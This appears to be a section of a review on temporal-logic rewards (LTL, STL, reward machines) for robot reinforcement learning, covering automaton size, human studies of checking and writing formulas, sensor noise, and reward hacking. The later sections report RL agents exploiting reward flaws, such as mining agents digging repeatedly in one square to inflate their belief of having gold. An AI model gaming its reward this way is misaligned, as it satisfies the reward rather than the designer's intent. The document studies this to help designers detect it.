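### When the automaton outgrows the formula

A short formula can produce a large automaton. If a robot has to visit n regions in a fixed order, the automaton only needs to count how many it has visited so far. If the order is free, the formula is simply "F r₁ and F r₂ and … and F rₙ", but the automaton needs a separate state for every set of regions the robot may already have visited:

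| Regions | States if the order is fixed | States if the order is free |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

A diagram with 1,024 states is too large to read, although its formula fits on one line. The robustness expression grows by only one term per region, but its value shows at most which region the robot missed by the most, and not how many of the other nine it has visited.

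Because of this growth, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues object that translated automata obscure the original task, and they write small machines by hand instead. Li and colleagues also warn that automata can grow rapidly, and suggest keeping several small ones, such as one for each standard subtask. Visiting ten regions in any order would then take ten automata with two states each. A person could read each automaton, but the learner would still face 1,024 combinations of states.

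The number of states is only a rough guide to readability. The cooking automaton had 22 states but was nearly a straight line, so a person can follow it step by step. The serving automaton had only 8 states but more branches for its size.

### People checking specifications

Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand the formulas themselves. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 relevant papers, none of which had anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications. They also cite the 2019 hot-dog paper as an example of work that assumes formal logic is readable.

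They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each consisting of a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. A designer has to ask much the same question about a reward, which is whether every behaviour that satisfies the formula is acceptable.

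On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found a winning plan, without checking for losing ones. Accepting a faulty specification is more dangerous for a designer than rejecting a valid one, because the faulty specification stays in use.

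Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (0.28), but the participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder, although all the specifications were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

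In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. They gave 55 adults a similar game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some participants only had to answer. Others had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the specification before calling it valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software also checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

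| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but drawing runs took about twice as long. All groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew did not satisfy the specification.

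When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to find winning runs but did not find a losing one. One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for revealing examples by using robustness to find runs that only just satisfy a specification. For the robot on the line, one such run is 5, 3, 1.9, 4, 7, 8.1, with a score of 0.1. Such runs would help a designer decide whether the thresholds are right. They would be less useful for finding a missing condition, because a run can break an unwritten rule and still satisfy all the written ones by large margins.

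Most participants in both studies were novices, and they had only one session with an unfamiliar game. A robotics engineer who works with the same specifications every day might do much better. The results count against the claim that formulas are easy to check, but they do not show which of the two rewards is easier to read, because neither study showed people an automaton or a robustness score.

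### Writing the formula

Writing a formula is harder than reading one. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and the audience did not notice. In the study, students and researchers translated formulas into English and English into formulas. In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues put similar questions about LTLf to students and to people at a symposium on finite-trace logics. They also tested students new to LTL.

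| Group | Logic | Wrong when translating into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | LTL | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | LTL | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | LTL | 24% | 47% |
| Students new to temporal logic, 2022 | LTL | 48% | 66% |
| Students, 2023 | LTLf | 16% | 21% |
| Students, 2024 | LTLf | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium respondents, 2023 | LTLf | 20% | 34% |

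The groups answered different selections of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group, including the specialists, made more mistakes when writing formulas. A reward designer has to write them, and the learning algorithm will optimise whatever formula it is given.

The most common mistake in writing LTL was to leave out "always". For the robot on the line, this would turn the safety rule "G s" into "s", which applies only to the starting position. A robot that went to x = 1 and then to x = 50 would satisfy the formula. Many people also mistakenly thought that "φ until ψ" does not require ψ ever to happen. They would read "(not c) U a" as allowing a robot to stay away from both regions forever, but the formula requires a visit to A.

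Tools can help a designer notice such mistakes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a program that displays the meaning of an STL formula and generates example signals, so that users can compare the formula with what they intended and revise it. Its developers found it useful for their own driving formulas even though they had a background in logic, but this evidence comes from their experience rather than a controlled comparison.

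Software can also write the formula. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates ordinary-language requirements into LTLf, with Virginia driving laws as a test case. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) translates into temporal logic, checks the formula's meaning, and uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for controlling how often predictions are wrong. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024), a language model proposes formulas and a search corrects them.

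An error rate for such a translator is only as reliable as the reference formulas its output is compared with, and the symposium results suggest that even specialists' formulas need checking. Even a correct translation will leave out anything missing from the original request. If a person has to read the formula to approve it, automatic translation spares them the difficult task of writing it but still requires them to check it, a task on which Siu and Hurley's participants did poorly.

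*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) avoids this by not requiring the user to read formulas. The program starts with up to millions of candidate LTLf formulas and shows the user example runs. The user marks each run as acceptable or not and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each answer eliminates the candidates inconsistent with it. The user only has to recognise the right behaviour, so misunderstanding "until" does no harm. However, the program can learn only distinctions that its candidates can express. For example, it can't learn a speed limit from any number of labelled runs if no proposition describes the robot's speed.

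### Conditions missing from the formula

A person may understand every symbol in a formula and still not notice that a requirement is missing. The formula for the robot on the line sets an upper limit of 10 but no lower limit. If there is a staircase at x = −5, the run 5, 3, −6, 4, 7, 9 sends the robot over the edge but still satisfies the formula. The automaton accepts the run, and the run's robustness is 1, the same as for T1.

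The experiments described earlier had milder omissions. The toast formula set no limit on joint effort, and the cart-pole formula for the STL reward machine did not include the pole.

Such an omission affects both kinds of reward, but the effects can differ. An automaton that gives reward only on acceptance gives the robot no reason to go further into A than necessary. Robustness may give more reward for a larger margin, which can push the robot towards a danger the formula leaves out. If the whole task were "eventually x below 2", the robot would get more reward the further left it went, and the highest reward would lie beyond the staircase.

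### Labels that misreport the world

Even a correct formula needs correct information about the environment. Suppose a faulty sensor reports the label a at x = 7 on T3. The automaton moves to "A seen", and when the robot reaches x = 9, it moves to "accepted" and gives a reward of 1. The record of progress is easy to read but false, and no later label corrects it.

Small position errors affect robustness less. If every reading is off by at most 0.5, the score changes by at most 0.5, so T3 still scores −2.5 or lower. But one large error has the same effect as a false label. If the sensor reads 1 instead of 7 on the second step, T3 scores 1.

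*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably distinguish gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like it. In one cell that contains pyrite, it estimates a 60% chance of gold. If it treats any probability of at least 50% as certain, it digs there, records that it has gold, and goes to the depot with nothing of value.

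Keeping a probability for each machine state can also fail, in a less obvious way. Suppose the robot digs in the same cell three times and treats each dig as a separate 60% chance of getting gold. Its belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, although the second and third digs provided no new evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that such repeated errors are correlated, because they come from the same model's estimate for the same cell. They therefore predict the machine state directly from the robot's whole history, instead of combining separate predictions about each label.

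Agents have exploited this flaw. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), agents that updated their beliefs as if each dig were independent usually learned to dig repeatedly in the same square. A method that accounted for the connection between the digs was much less sensitive to errors in the labels.

Noise causes a further problem when the agent has to learn the reward machine itself, because false labels can lead it to learn the wrong one. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes each sensor by how often it detects an event that happens and how often it correctly reports that the event did not happen. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the event is, given the sensor's reading. This probability can be low for rare events, even when the sensor is accurate. If a sensor is right 95% of the time in both cases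 and the event occurs on 2% of steps, a detection is correct only about 28% of the time.

Their program searches for a small machine that fits the recorded runs, and it penalizes a failure to fit a run more heavily when the run's labels are more certain. It learns a new machine whenever the current one appears not to fit a run. In the extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, agents with learned machines performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones, and better than agents that used a recurrent network for memory.

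However, a learned machine can be good enough for training without being correct, so a person who reads it may misunderstand the task. Both lines of work also depend on reliable information about success. Li, Chen and colleagues assume that the robot receives the true rewards during training, and Parać and colleagues assume that the agent always knows whether an episode has achieved the goal. If a designer instead calculates the reward from the faulty labels, the agent is rewarded according to the sensor's readings, including the wrong ones.

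### Readability and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that an interpretable reward makes reward hacking less likely by making it easier to match the robot's objective to human intentions. Their experiments did not test this claim. They judged success by the formula, so a robot that exploited a gap in the formula would have counted as a success. They also did not compare their results with those of designers who used a less readable reward.

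The argument depends on designers noticing flaws when they read a reward. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people missed more than half of the specifications that allowed a loss. Such specifications might still be easier to check than a hand-written sum of weighted terms, but nobody in these studies had to check such a sum.

Readability may help more after training has revealed a problem. In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' cart-pole task, one line of STL was enough to describe the policies that got stuck after reaching region A. The original reward machine was small and easy to read, but policies trained with it still got stuck. The mining robot that dug repeatedly in the same square also had a simple reward machine, and its mistake came from the labels.

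Measuring reward hacking requires a standard of success that is separate from the reward. Adalat and Belardinelli's tests of reward monitors included such a standard, but they compared how well agents learned, not how well people could spot flaws. In a direct test, designers would receive the same faulty task written as a formula, an automaton, a robustness score and a hand-written reward. Researchers would then count the faults the designers found before training and how often the trained agents exploited the faults the designers missed.
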